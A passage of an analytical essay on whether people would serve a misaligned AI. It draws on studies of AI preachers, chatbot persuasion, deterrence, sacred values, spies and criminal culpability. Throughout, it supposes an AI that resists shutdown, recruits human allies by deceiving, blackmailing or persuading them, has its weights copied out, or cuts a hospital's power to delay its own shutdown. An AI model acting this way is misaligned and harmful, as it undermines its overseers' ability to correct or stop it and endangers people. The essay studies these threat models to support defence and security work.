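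The second study dealt with this problem by randomly assigning 239 people at a Taoist temple in Singapore to hear the same sermon from a priest or from Pepper, a small humanoid robot. Pepper's listeners again found the preacher less credible and donated less, and they were less willing to hand out leaflets for the temple. In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Those who believed an AI had written it found it less credible, partly because they thought an AI had less capacity to think and feel.

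Jackson and colleagues explain the results with a theory from the study of cultural evolution, which holds that people judge whether a preacher really believes by looking for sacrifices, such as fasting, celibacy or giving up a well-paid job. A robot gives up nothing, so its sermon comes with no such evidence of belief. Any AI that asks people to make sacrifices faces the same obstacle.

But Mindar and Pepper recited scripts, so the studies did not test anything like a modern chatbot, which can answer a grieving person's questions at any hour. Yang Mun's popularity also suggests that the credibility problem may disappear when followers don't know that the preacher is artificial.

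Religious belief may sometimes make people more open to AI. In 2023, the marketing researchers Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. They reminded some people of God and then asked whether they would rather follow a human's or an AI's recommendation on choices ranging from films and food to investment funds and dental treatment. Those reminded of God were more willing to consider the AI's advice. The researchers argued that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes and makes a human adviser less attractive.

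They also analysed data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and found a matching pattern in the use of automated financial advisers. This second finding is only a correlation, and countries and people differ in many ways besides religion.

The experiments also call for some caution, because studies of how reminders of God affect behavior have had mixed results. In a 2007 study, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan gave people $10 to share with a stranger. Those who had first unscrambled sentences containing religious words gave away $4.22 on average, against $1.84 for the others. When Gomes and McCullough repeated the experiment in 2015 with several hundred people, they found no clear effect. Karataş and Cutright used different methods and ran their experiment many times, so their result may be more reliable. Even if it is, letting an AI choose a mutual fund is very different from obeying it against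 other people.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Jackson's participants doubted a machine that spoke about God, while Karataş and Cutright's accepted dinner recommendations from one. Religious people might therefore resist an AI prophet and still rely heavily on AI for advice.

### Would this teaching keep believers from following an AI?

Official teaching alone is a weak restraint on believers. The Catholic Church forbids artificial contraception, but in a 2016 Pew survey only about 8% of American Catholics called it morally wrong. Most churches also reject astrology and reincarnation, but in 2018 Pew found that about six in ten American Christians believed in at least one of astrology, reincarnation, psychics, and spiritual energy in physical objects. Someone who already believes that a crystal holds spiritual energy may be willing to believe something similar about a chatbot.

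A congregation probably restrains people more than a document does. The converts Lofland and Stark studied, for example, had no settled church and few outside ties to hold them back. A woman who sees the same fifty people every Sunday will find it hard to hide a new devotion to a machine, and one of them will probably tell her what they think of it. People who watch Yang Mun alone on their phones lack this protection.

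Bans on idolatry forbid believers from treating an AI as God, but they are much less effective against the belief that God is speaking through an AI. *Image and Artifact* denies that any machine can impart the Holy Spirit. A reader of the Bible could reply that God spoke through a donkey in the story of Balaam, and so could speak through a chatbot. She would not consider herself an idolater, so her pastor would have to persuade her that this particular message was false.

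A ban on treating AI as a god does not stop someone from helping an AI system out of compassion, because they think it can suffer. Christian documents that deny AI a soul or personhood leave little room for this, but Buddhists owe compassion to all sentient beings, and some take the possibility of a sentient machine seriously. The Dalai Lama has said he could not rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer. A Buddhist who shares this view might object to deleting an AI, though the same compassion would forbid helping it harm people.

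Religious leaders could do more good by speaking about a particular system than by restating doctrine. Some have begun to organise. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports a joint statement from a meeting in Rome, whose signatories included the president of America's National Association of Evangelicals and several rabbis. If an AI system asked for followers, clergy like these could warn their congregations within days, and many people would believe them more readily than the government or the company that built it. But they could not reach the growing number of people with no religion, and a devotee who trusted the AI more than her pastor might take the warning as proof that the AI was telling the truth.

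## What could committed followers do for a misaligned AI?

A devotee of an AI system would still be one person with ordinary means. How much she mattered to the system would depend on what it could not do without people, and on whether it could get the same help from someone who did not believe in it.

### Why a misaligned AI might look for allies

An AI that runs in a data centre is vulnerable because people can turn the data centre off. Some writers on AI risk therefore expect a misaligned AI to seek human allies before it has robots or weapons. Allies could hold property and computers in their own names. In these scenarios, the AI usually recruits them through deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment later, none of which requires them to be devoted to it.

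The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* warns that a bad actor could give an AI an aim that leads it to reduce human control, such as preserving itself, and could dismantle any safeguards in the way. In this context, the paper mentions terrorists and people who see advanced AI systems as humanity's "natural successors". Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* called the second group "AI sympathizers". In this scenario, they would make the AI dangerous themselves rather than answer its call for help. The UK government (2023) published the paper to inform that year's AI Safety Summit and did not adopt it as policy. The paper also acknowledges that experts disagree sharply about whether AI systems will ever try to reduce human control.

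People who discuss the problem online distinguish two types of people who would knowingly support a misaligned AI. Some would share the AI's aims, while others would be attached to the AI itself and back it whatever it wanted. Suppose an AI set out to make as many paperclips as possible and used nuclear threats to get its way. The first type might think that endless paperclips, or peace under a single nuclear power, justified the threats. The second type might not care about paperclips but would be happy for the AI because they saw it as a friend.

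An AI with an aim that almost nobody shares, such as filling the world with paperclips, would have to lie to attract the first type of follower, and would lose them if they learned the truth. It would not need to lie about its aims to the second type, as long as it kept their affection. People who love a chatbot may therefore be more dependable followers for such an AI than people who have read successionist philosophy. But their loyalty may not extend to any other model, as some GPT-4o users showed.

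### What each kind of helper offers

Committed helpers are better than paid, coerced or unwitting ones at some tasks and worse at others. The comparison below is a judgement, since nobody has observed such helpers working for a misaligned AI.

| | Committed | Paid | Coerced | Unwitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | High, even without instructions | Limited to the job | As little as possible | Good, but only on the task they think they have |
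| Endurance | Until they lose faith | Until the money stops | Until the threat ends | Until they learn the truth |
| Secrecy | Willing, but tempted to preach | May sell the secret | May go to the police | Cannot reveal what they do not know |
| Public advocacy | Sincere | Worthless once the payment comes out | Reluctant | Sincere, and easier for others to trust |
| Positions of trust | Few, unless a believer already has the job | Some, at a high price | Some, if the AI knows a damaging secret | Many, since most people in such jobs are honest |

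The clearest advantage of committed followers is that they can keep working without instructions, when a hired worker would go home. They can ask themselves what the AI would want and do it, even after somebody has switched the AI off. #Keep4o's supporters did this lawfully in August 2025, when they persuaded OpenAI to bring back a model that most of them could no longer use.

Followers who act on their own initiative can also harm the AI's cause. If they misjudge what it wants, they may expose what it is doing or make threats that turn the public against it.

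Faith also makes secrecy harder. Spiralists feel a duty to spread their message, and a year of posting manifestos on Reddit makes someone a poor candidate for a job that requires a security clearance. An AI would have trouble finding followers who publicly promote it and also hold positions of trust, so it would probably need different people for each role.

### One insider or a million supporters

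The physicist Klaus Fuchs shows how much a single believer in the right job can do. Fuchs was a committed communist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, and in 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb out of conviction, not for money. Soviet sympathisers without his access could not have supplied it, however many there were. His equivalent at an AI company might be an engineer with access to a model's weights, or a manager who must approve a shutdown. Such a person does not need to belong to a movement and would attract less suspicion by acting alone.

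A large movement could protect an AI openly. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* (2025) argues that broad human support would make it politically damaging to act against an AI. However, the post describes its scenario as very uncertain and assumes that AI stays only moderately capable for a long time.

Members of such a movement would mostly vote, sign petitions and go to court, as they have every right to do. Many would not be committed helpers in the strict sense, because they would sincerely believe that the AI was safe. A government could not, and should not, arrest millions of voters for supporting an AI, as it could arrest an engineer for stealing one. It would have to change their minds, which might take too long to avert the danger.

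### How far can a chatbot move people?

An AI could only gain supporters on that scale by persuading people, and researchers have measured how persuasive chatbots are in tens of thousands of conversations.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of about nine minutes. The leading models raised agreement by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

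People's choice of candidate is harder to shift. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support moved by 2 or 3 points, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A misaligned AI might not tell people this, which could make it more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found in a British experiment that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive.

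AI systems now persuade people better than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people that set AI systems against professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

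The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so a dishonest AI would not be at a disadvantage.

Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

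Chatbots can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults could sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, whereas opinions changed mainly among those who had not. This suggests that an AI that needs active help would do better to approach existing sympathisers than to convert opponents, which makes today's small movements more important than their size implies.

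### From ten points to devotion

A ten-point shift on a survey scale is much weaker than devotion. It could mean that everyone moved from 45 to 55, from mild disagreement to mild agreement. People risk nothing by moving a slider, and the statements concerned ordinary British policies, on which many people have no strong view. A committed helper has to believe that an AI matters, that this particular AI deserves support, and that supporting it justifies acting against other people. She then has to act, at some risk to herself.

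The actions in these experiments also took little time or money. Signing a petition takes a minute. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect.

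The best evidence on longer contact, such as people have with companion chatbots, comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer for some people and colder for others. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised people's sadness at parting by about 6 points out of 100 and their belief that AI is really conscious by about 5. They also moved people about 14 points along a scale from seeing the AI as a tool to seeing it as a friend.

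At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Some of this was probably politeness, but the odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Even so, participants on average saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, and most did not think AI was conscious. Over the weeks, they also found the warm versions less engaging and felt less understood.

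The researchers never asked anyone to take a risk for the chatbot, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't let them. The model was also much less capable than today's leading ones, and four weeks is short compared with a friendship that lasts years.

A small change in the average can also come with a large change at the extremes, where committed helpers would come from. Suppose willingness to help an AI follows a bell curve, and only people at least four standard deviations above the average, about one in 32,000, would really do it. If conversations with the AI raised everyone's willingness by 0.4 of a standard deviation, about one in 6,300 would help, or five times as many. Hardly anyone would notice the change in the average person. Nobody knows whether willingness follows such a curve, and a shift that fades within months would have to be renewed.

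### An AI that needs no believers

A misaligned AI might not need committed followers, since deceiving someone briefly is much easier than winning their devotion. AI agents can already hire people for errands, and an honest employee who trusts a false message may grant the same access a believer would.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could make human supporters unnecessary. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If machines that obeyed one person could do these jobs, that person could seize power without persuading anyone to help, and could later replace even loyal supporters.

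Human labour also looks unimportant compared with what AI copies could supply. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. Ten thousand full-time followers, equal to the highest estimate of Spiralism's cases, would add only 0.2% to the labour of one million copies.

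Forethought is mainly concerned with human leaders who use AI to take power, but it is reasonable to infer that a misaligned AI could do without supporters too, because a system that controlled the soldiers and workers would not need a human leader either. Forethought also considers a coup in which the AI systems only appear to be loyal and later take power from the person who used them. That person, acting out of ambition, would unknowingly have helped a misaligned AI more than any worshipper.

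But the argument applies only once machines can do the jobs that matter and people have put them in charge of those jobs. Forethought describes systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Until then, even an AI that had no use for people's labour would still need their authority and their legal rights, such as the right to vote, which it could not get by running more copies of itself.

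### When believers would matter most

Believers would matter most if people discovered that an AI was misaligned before it could operate without human help. While its aims are secret, it can get most of what it needs from people who suspect nothing, and believers add little except the risk of a leak. Discovery would change this within days, because unwitting and coerced helpers would have reason to stop, and banks could freeze the money the AI used to pay others. The people still willing to help would mostly be those who had known its aims all along or who loved the AI too much to believe the accusation.

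Most committed followers would have no special access to the AI and could do little more than protest, but a single follower who controlled a copy of the model might be able to restart it after everyone else thought it was gone. A mass movement would matter more if the decision to shut the AI down were slow and public, for example because it needed a vote in parliament or because hospitals and power companies had come to depend on the system. If a few engineers could switch it off as soon as they discovered the problem, its supporters would have no time to organise, and the engineers' loyalty would matter more than the size of the movement.

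## Are believers harder to deter than paid helpers?

Believers are harder to buy off than paid helpers, and probably harder to frighten with long prison sentences. But they are often easier to spot, and some lose their faith. A high chance of arrest can stop either kind of helper.

### What it takes to deter someone

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. In its simplest form, the model predicts that a person will go ahead if

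*b* > *pF*

Here *b* is what the person gains, *p* is the chance of punishment and *F* is how much the punishment would cost them, expressed in money.

Suppose a misaligned AI offers an engineer $50,000 to smuggle out a copy of its weights. He thinks he has a 10% chance of going to prison, which he dreads as much as losing $1 million. The expected penalty is $100,000, twice the fee, so he refuses.

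His colleague wants no fee. She believes in the AI's cause and would give up $500,000 of her own money to get the copy out. The expected penalty is still $100,000, so she goes ahead.

| Helper | Penalty needed if the chance of punishment is 10% | Chance of punishment needed if the penalty is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $50,000 | Over $500,000 | Over 5% |
| Believer who values the act at $500,000 | Over $5 million | Over 50% |
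| The same believer, if an arrest also stops the copy getting out | Over $4.5 million | Over 33% |
| Believer who holds the cause sacred | No penalty is enough | No chance is enough |

Courts can threaten little beyond life imprisonment, so they cannot keep raising penalties. It may be more practical to catch the believer before the copy of the AI system gets out, so that she risks her freedom without achieving her aim.

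Better security can also deter her without a harsher punishment. Suppose she values the AI's survival at $10 million and thinks her help would raise its chances by five percentage points, which makes helping worth $500,000 to her. If better security cut that increase to half a point, helping would be worth only $50,000 to her, and the original threat would be enough to deter her.

This reasoning fails when the cause is a sacred value, one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material gain, because there is then no figure to put into the model. But even a believer who would accept any punishment has reason to avoid arrest, because she can do little for the AI from prison. A high risk of arrest might make her wait or choose a safer way to help, though it would not make her change sides.

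Punishment can even attract a believer if it brings honour. Suppose she sees prison as a $1 million loss, but her friends treat prisoners as martyrs and she values their admiration at $1.2 million. Prison would then leave her $200,000 better off, and a 10% chance of it would add $20,000 to the appeal of the act. This effect depends on an audience, though, and someone who is devoted to a chatbot in private has no fellow believers to admire her, although the chatbot could still call her a hero.

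### When an offer of money backfires

People do not always mean it when they call something sacred. In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, participants fairly easily gave up values they called sacred. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed people who had much more at stake: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

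Each participant reacted to a hypothetical peace deal. In one version for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and there would be two states. A random third of the participants saw only this basic deal. Another third saw the basic deal with an added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The remaining third saw the basic deal with the added condition that the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

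About 46% of the settlers said that Jews may never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. The researchers called such people moral absolutists. By similar tests, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees were also absolutists. Adding money or another material benefit to the deal made absolutists angrier about it and more supportive of violence against it. The same offer made people who disliked the deal but did not hold the issue sacred less angry and less supportive of violence.

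A sacrifice by the other side worked better. It cut by three-quarters the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support violence, and roughly halved the odds that an absolutist refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack.

These were reactions to hypothetical deals, and nobody had to act on them. The offers were also made publicly to a whole people, and a settler who was furious at the sale of his country might still quietly accept money for his house. The experiments tested only rewards, but there is some evidence that penalties can backfire too. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reports that sanctions against Iran's nuclear programme increased support for the programme among some Iranians, mostly religious supporters of the government in rural areas.

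If an AI's followers held it sacred, offering them compensation for its shutdown might make them angrier. Promising to keep the weights and admitting that the loss matters might work better. Nobody has tested this on people devoted to an AI, or measured how many of them hold it sacred. Many of #Keep4o's supporters only wanted a product back, and a good replacement might satisfy them.

### Fighters and prisoners

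*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) reports on 56 fighters questioned in early 2016 on the front line against Islamic State in northern Iraq. They were asked to choose between their most important values, such as an independent Kurdistan, and the groups they felt closest to. About 59% chose at least one value over their own family, and those who did were more willing to make serious sacrifices.

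The researchers gave a similar choice to 545 people in Spain who held a value sacred and felt inseparable from a group, usually their family. More than 77% chose family over the value. Those who chose the value were again more willing to make sacrifices for it.

More than half of the fighters had been wounded in battle, and the wounded expressed more willingness to sacrifice than the others. Because people can easily exaggerate their courage in a survey, this makes their answers more believable. But the wounds may have deepened their commitment instead of resulting from it, and the sample was small. Even people at war did not offer to sacrifice everything, as the three groups of fighters averaged only between 1.7 and 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 5.

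The researchers theorize that people are most willing to make sacrifices when they hold a value sacred and also feel at one with a group that shares it. Unlike fighters, who have comrades, many chatbot users have no such group, only the chatbot.

Punishment does not necessarily weaken belief. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* (Gómez, Atran and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 277 men in 35 Spanish prisons, including 57 convicted Islamist terrorists and 79 members of Latino gangs. The terrorists were about as willing as the gang members to make sacrifices for their group, but more willing to make them for their values. Atran reports that after serving an average of nearly five years, the terrorists felt as attached to their group and religion as they remembered feeling before prison, while the gang members' attachment had faded.

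These results depend on prisoners' memories of how they once felt. The main survey also asked about smaller sacrifices, such as giving up prison income, and left out willingness to die because that question had upset some prisoners in a preliminary study. Gómez and colleagues did find that bonds with family, prison staff and the justice system could make terrorists less willing to sacrifice. If the same is true of an AI's followers, decent treatment after an arrest may do more to change their minds than a longer sentence.

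Brain scans provide weaker evidence. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* describes a study of supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, a militant group associated with Al Qaeda. A brain region involved in deliberate control was less active when the supporters decided about sacred values than about other values. This fits the idea that they weighed costs less, but it cannot show that they ignored costs. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out that such studies chose participants for their extreme views, so they provide little evidence about the average AI enthusiast.

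### What American spies wanted

Spies are a closer comparison, because they knowingly help a foreign power against their own country, sometimes for money and sometimes out of belief. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) used public sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences.

| Began spying | Money was the main motive | Divided loyalties were the main motive | Received no payment |
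|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 44% | 22% | 35% |
| 1980–1989 | 63% | 18% | 60% |
| 1990–2015 | 37% | 35% | 68% |

Herbig uses "divided loyalties" to mean putting another country or cause before the United States. The term covers both communists and people who felt loyal to the country where they were born. This group's share grew partly because the data came to include more kinds of offence, such as leaks and illegal exports. Coercion was the main motive in only five cases, all of which began before 1980.

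Most of the 94 unpaid spies were not believers. The authorities stopped about half of them before they could hand anything over and collect their money. Only 24 acted out of ideology or divided loyalties and so did not seek payment. Among these were Walter and Gwendolyn Myers, who spied for Cuba for three decades because they believed in its revolution.

Ana Montes, another unpaid spy for Cuba, was a senior analyst of Cuban affairs at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. She began working for Cuba in the mid-1980s because she opposed American policy in Latin America, and she accepted little beyond her expenses. She memorised secret documents at work and typed them up at home, so she did not have to carry papers out of the building. Despite the threat of a long sentence, she spied for some 16 years, until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She was sentenced to 25 years in prison the next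 year, and told the judge that she had obeyed her conscience instead of the law.

But punishment did not deter the paid spies either, and some of them took great risks for very little money. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote 30 reports for a Chinese contact between 1997 and 2008, many of them while he worked for the Pentagon. He earned $800 to $1,500 per report, or at most $45,000 in total, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Becker's model can explain this if Fondren thought he would almost certainly get away with it. The engineer who turned down $50,000 might have accepted it if he had thought the risk of prison was 1% instead of 10%.

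Paid helpers can also value money as a sign of success. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, first wanted $50,000 to pay his debts. He later said the money mattered because it showed he was not a failure. A higher offer might not have tempted him to change sides if he mainly wanted respect.

Herbig's figures cannot show whether believers or paid helpers are easier to deter, because they cover only people who were not deterred. They may also undercount believers. Unpaid spies have no unexplained cash or new car to attract attention, so some may never have been discovered.

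### How fanatical are successionists?

A believer with strong convictions may still obey the law, listen to objections and refuse to hurt anyone. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and co-authors reserve the word "fanatic" for people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs and morals, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including violence.

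People can have each characteristic to a different degree, and the most dangerous fanatics have all three. Someone who hates an enemy but has doubts may change his mind, and someone who is certain and hateful but rejects violence may do little harm. The essay contrasts fanatics with Martin Luther King, who held radical views but was open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

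Philosophers do not agree on a definition of fanaticism. Katsafanas's *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism* finds that most accounts share unwavering commitment, rigid certainty and a willingness to impose costs on oneself and others. The willingness to bear costs matters most for deterrence, because punishment works by imposing them. Katsafanas also notes that people in the nineteenth century called both abolitionists and their opponents fanatics, so the label is a poor guide to who is right.

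The best-known successionists are not fanatics by the Althaus definition. Derek Shiller accepts that readers may reject one of his assumptions, so he does not claim absolute certainty. Richard Sutton is much surer that AI will succeed humanity, but he wants the change to be voluntary. Matthew Barnett opposes violent replacement. Some successionists divide people into sides, as Larry Page reportedly did when he called Elon Musk a "speciesist", but that insult falls far short of hatred. Hugo de Garis's Cosmists might show all three characteristics in the war he predicts, but they are not an existing movement.

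Followers of particular chatbots are harder to judge. Some Spiralists seem certain that their persona is conscious, but the movement's only known offence is spamming online forums. If some of GPT-4o's defenders did send death threats, they were at least willing to frighten people, whatever they believed about the model.

A successionist can also be hard to deter even if she isn't certain of anything. If she helps an AI because the possible stakes are so large, time in prison will matter little to her by comparison. But she is easier to reason with than a fanatic, because new evidence about the AI might change her mind, while a fanatic would ignore it.

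### Believers who talk, quarrel and leave

Many believers are easy to find because they want to spread their views. An AI company that wanted to know which of its engineers sympathised with succession could learn something from their posts. It would have to be careful, because most of those people would never break the law, and treating them as suspects could create the sense of persecution that hardens a movement. Paid helpers are harder to identify this way because they have no such opinions to reveal, and they may seem loyal until they accept an offer.

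Believers can learn to keep quiet. Montes criticised American policy openly as a graduate student, which is how Cuban intelligence noticed her. Once she was working for Cuba, she kept her views to herself. The believers who are easiest to find may therefore be the least dangerous.

Members of movements also quarrel, and those who leave can take secrets with them. Elizabeth Bentley, an American communist, carried messages for Soviet intelligence and helped run its sources in Washington. After her Soviet superiors took away her contacts, she went to the FBI in 1945 and named dozens of people.

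Others leave because their side betrays what they believed in. In February 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin's crimes in a speech to party officials, and that November Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. The British Communist Party lost about a quarter of its members within two years. Many communists had dismissed decades of Western newspaper reports about Stalin's crimes as propaganda, but that was much harder to do when the head of the Soviet party described the crimes himself.

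An AI's followers might similarly ignore a warning from the company that wants to shut it down, but believe the AI's own private messages or a critic from their own movement. The evidence would have to show that the AI had betrayed their cause. In studies that Atran describes, the most devoted people chose their sacred value over their group when the group no longer shared it. A successionist might therefore abandon an AI she caught lying, though someone who loved the AI for itself might not.

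Believers may also lose faith too late to prevent harm. Klaus Fuchs had begun to doubt Soviet policy by the time he confessed in January 1950. His confession allowed Britain to prosecute him without revealing in court the decoded Soviet messages that had identified him. But he had given the Soviets the plan of the plutonium bomb almost five years earlier. Similarly, a believer who smuggled out an AI's weights could regret it within a week and still be unable to get them back.

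### The chance of arrest matters more than the sentence

In the simple version of Becker's model, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment, so a 10% chance of losing $2 million is as bad as a 20% chance of losing $1 million. But in *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes from decades of research that the certainty of arrest deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

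He bases his conclusion about sentences largely on five studies:

- In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced a certain and imminent, but short, stay in jail.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people with two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction.
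- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicides.
- Young people in Florida did not commit noticeably fewer crimes when they turned 18, although they then faced the harsher adult courts.
- Young men in a national survey thought jail was more likely once they reached the age at which adult courts would try them, but they did not report committing fewer crimes.

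The results suggest that some punishment is necessary, but that making a long sentence longer achieves little. Nagin suggests one reason is that people who are arrested can lose their jobs and their families' respect whatever sentence they receive, and may fear this more than the sentence.

These studies are about fines, guns and ordinary crime, so they do not show how believers would respond. Whether fear of arrest deters believers probably depends on whom they know. An engineer with a mortgage and a sceptical husband has as much to lose from an arrest as an ordinary thief does. But if all her friends belong to the movement, they may praise her for being arrested.

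An early arrest can stop a believer even when the risk of arrest does not frighten her. An AI company could record every attempt to copy a model's weights and require two people to approve each one. Whether her commitment was strong or weak, a believer would then have to recruit or deceive a colleague, who might report her.

### Outbidding and replacing a helper

A government that cannot frighten a paid helper can try to outbid the AI. If the AI offers $50,000, a reward of $60,000 for reporting the offer should persuade a helper who cares only about money. The AI could raise its bid, so the result would depend partly on how much money it had. But only the authorities can offer a shorter prison sentence. Tai Shen Kuo, the businessman who passed Fondren's reports to China and whose main motive was money, was sentenced to more than 15 years. A judge later cut this to five, partly because Kuo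 had helped to convict Fondren.

However, an AI that loses a paid helper can hire another. If the law deterred 99.9% of the roughly 539,000 people who registered on RentAHuman soon after it opened, more than 500 would remain, and the AI may need only one. A believer who leaves is much harder to replace, because the AI has to find or win over someone else who cares about it.

Looking for a new paid helper is risky for the AI. If each person it approaches has a 10% chance of reporting it, approaching ten people gives a 65% chance that at least one will. Paid helpers are also no easier to replace than believers in jobs that few people hold. If only 20 engineers can copy the weights, the AI cannot easily replace any of them.

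Which helper is harder to stop therefore depends on the method:

| | Committed helper | Paid helper |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentences | Little effect, and may inspire defiance | Little effect once sentences are already long |
| Higher chance of arrest | May wait or choose a safer method | More likely to refuse |
| Offer of money | May cause offence | May win the helper over |
| Watching for warning signs | Works on those who talk openly | Difficult until the helper starts to spend the money |
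| Proof that the AI has betrayed its cause | May end support, unless the loyalty is to the AI itself | Matters little if the AI still pays |
| Arrest | Belief may survive prison | Often a reason to inform on others |
| Removing one helper | The AI may struggle to find another | Easy to replace, except in positions of trust |

An AI company will rarely know in advance whether a helper is a believer or is being paid. Strict controls on who can copy or restart a model are a better safeguard than threats or rewards because they do not depend on what the helper wants.

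## Are believers more to blame than helpers who are coerced or deceived?

Believers are usually more to blame than people whom an AI has threatened or deceived, because believers know what they are doing and could refuse. It is much less clear that they are more to blame than paid helpers. A helper's reasons matter a great deal to a court and to the family of anyone who gets hurt, though they make little difference to a security system.

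### One power cut, four engineers

Suppose a misaligned AI wants to delay its shutdown by cutting the power to one district of a city. The district has a small hospital with a broken backup generator, and a patient on a ventilator will die if the power fails. The AI approaches one engineer in each of four otherwise identical cities, and all four cut the power.

| Engineer | Knew the patient would die | Free to refuse | Aim |
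|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Yes | Yes | To keep the AI running |
| Paid | Yes | Yes | To earn $50,000 |
| Coerced | Yes | Only at the cost of his daughter's life | To save his daughter |
| Deceived | No, a forged work order said the hospital was empty | Yes, but saw no reason to | To do her job |

All four made the same contribution to the death, so any difference in blame has to come from their knowledge, freedom or intentions. The deceived engineer is the least to blame if she had good reason to trust the work order. If it came from a strange address and she didn't ring the hospital, she deserves some blame for carelessness. The coerced engineer knew about the patient, who also had a family, and some people will think he did wrong, but few parents could be sure they would have done better. The believer and the paid helper knew what they were doing and were free to refuse.

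Outside a thought experiment, the helpers would also differ in what they did. A believer might herself suggest the power cut or talk a colleague into helping, and she would be more to blame if she did.

### The Model Penal Code's ladder

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a set of model laws that influenced new criminal codes in 34 American states, defines four states of mind, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists from most to least culpable. The grades of homicide below come from Open Casebook's *Appendix*, which reprints parts of the Code.

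| State of mind | Meaning | Example | Usual grade of homicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to cause the death | An engineer cuts the power in order to kill the patient | Murder |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of causing the death | An engineer knows that the generator is broken | Murder |
| Recklessness | The person consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk | An engineer has heard that the generator often fails | Manslaughter |
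| Negligence | The person should have noticed such a risk but didn't | An engineer never thinks to ask about the hospital | Negligent homicide |

Purpose usually ranks as worst because someone who aims at a death has a reason to make sure it happens. If a nurse ran in with a hand-operated pump, an engineer who wanted the patient dead would have a reason to stop her, while one who merely expected the death would be relieved.

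The believer would be relieved too, so she belongs on the second rung with the paid helper. Her purpose is to save the AI, and the patient's death doesn't help her do that. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives a similar example, in which a children's rights activist blows up a factory that uses child labour. The activist would rather not hurt the night guard but is practically certain that the explosion will kill him, and so acts knowingly. A believer would reach the top rung only if she wanted people dead, perhaps because she thought the world would be better without them. Under the Code the charge would be the same, since killing knowingly and killing on purpose are both murder.

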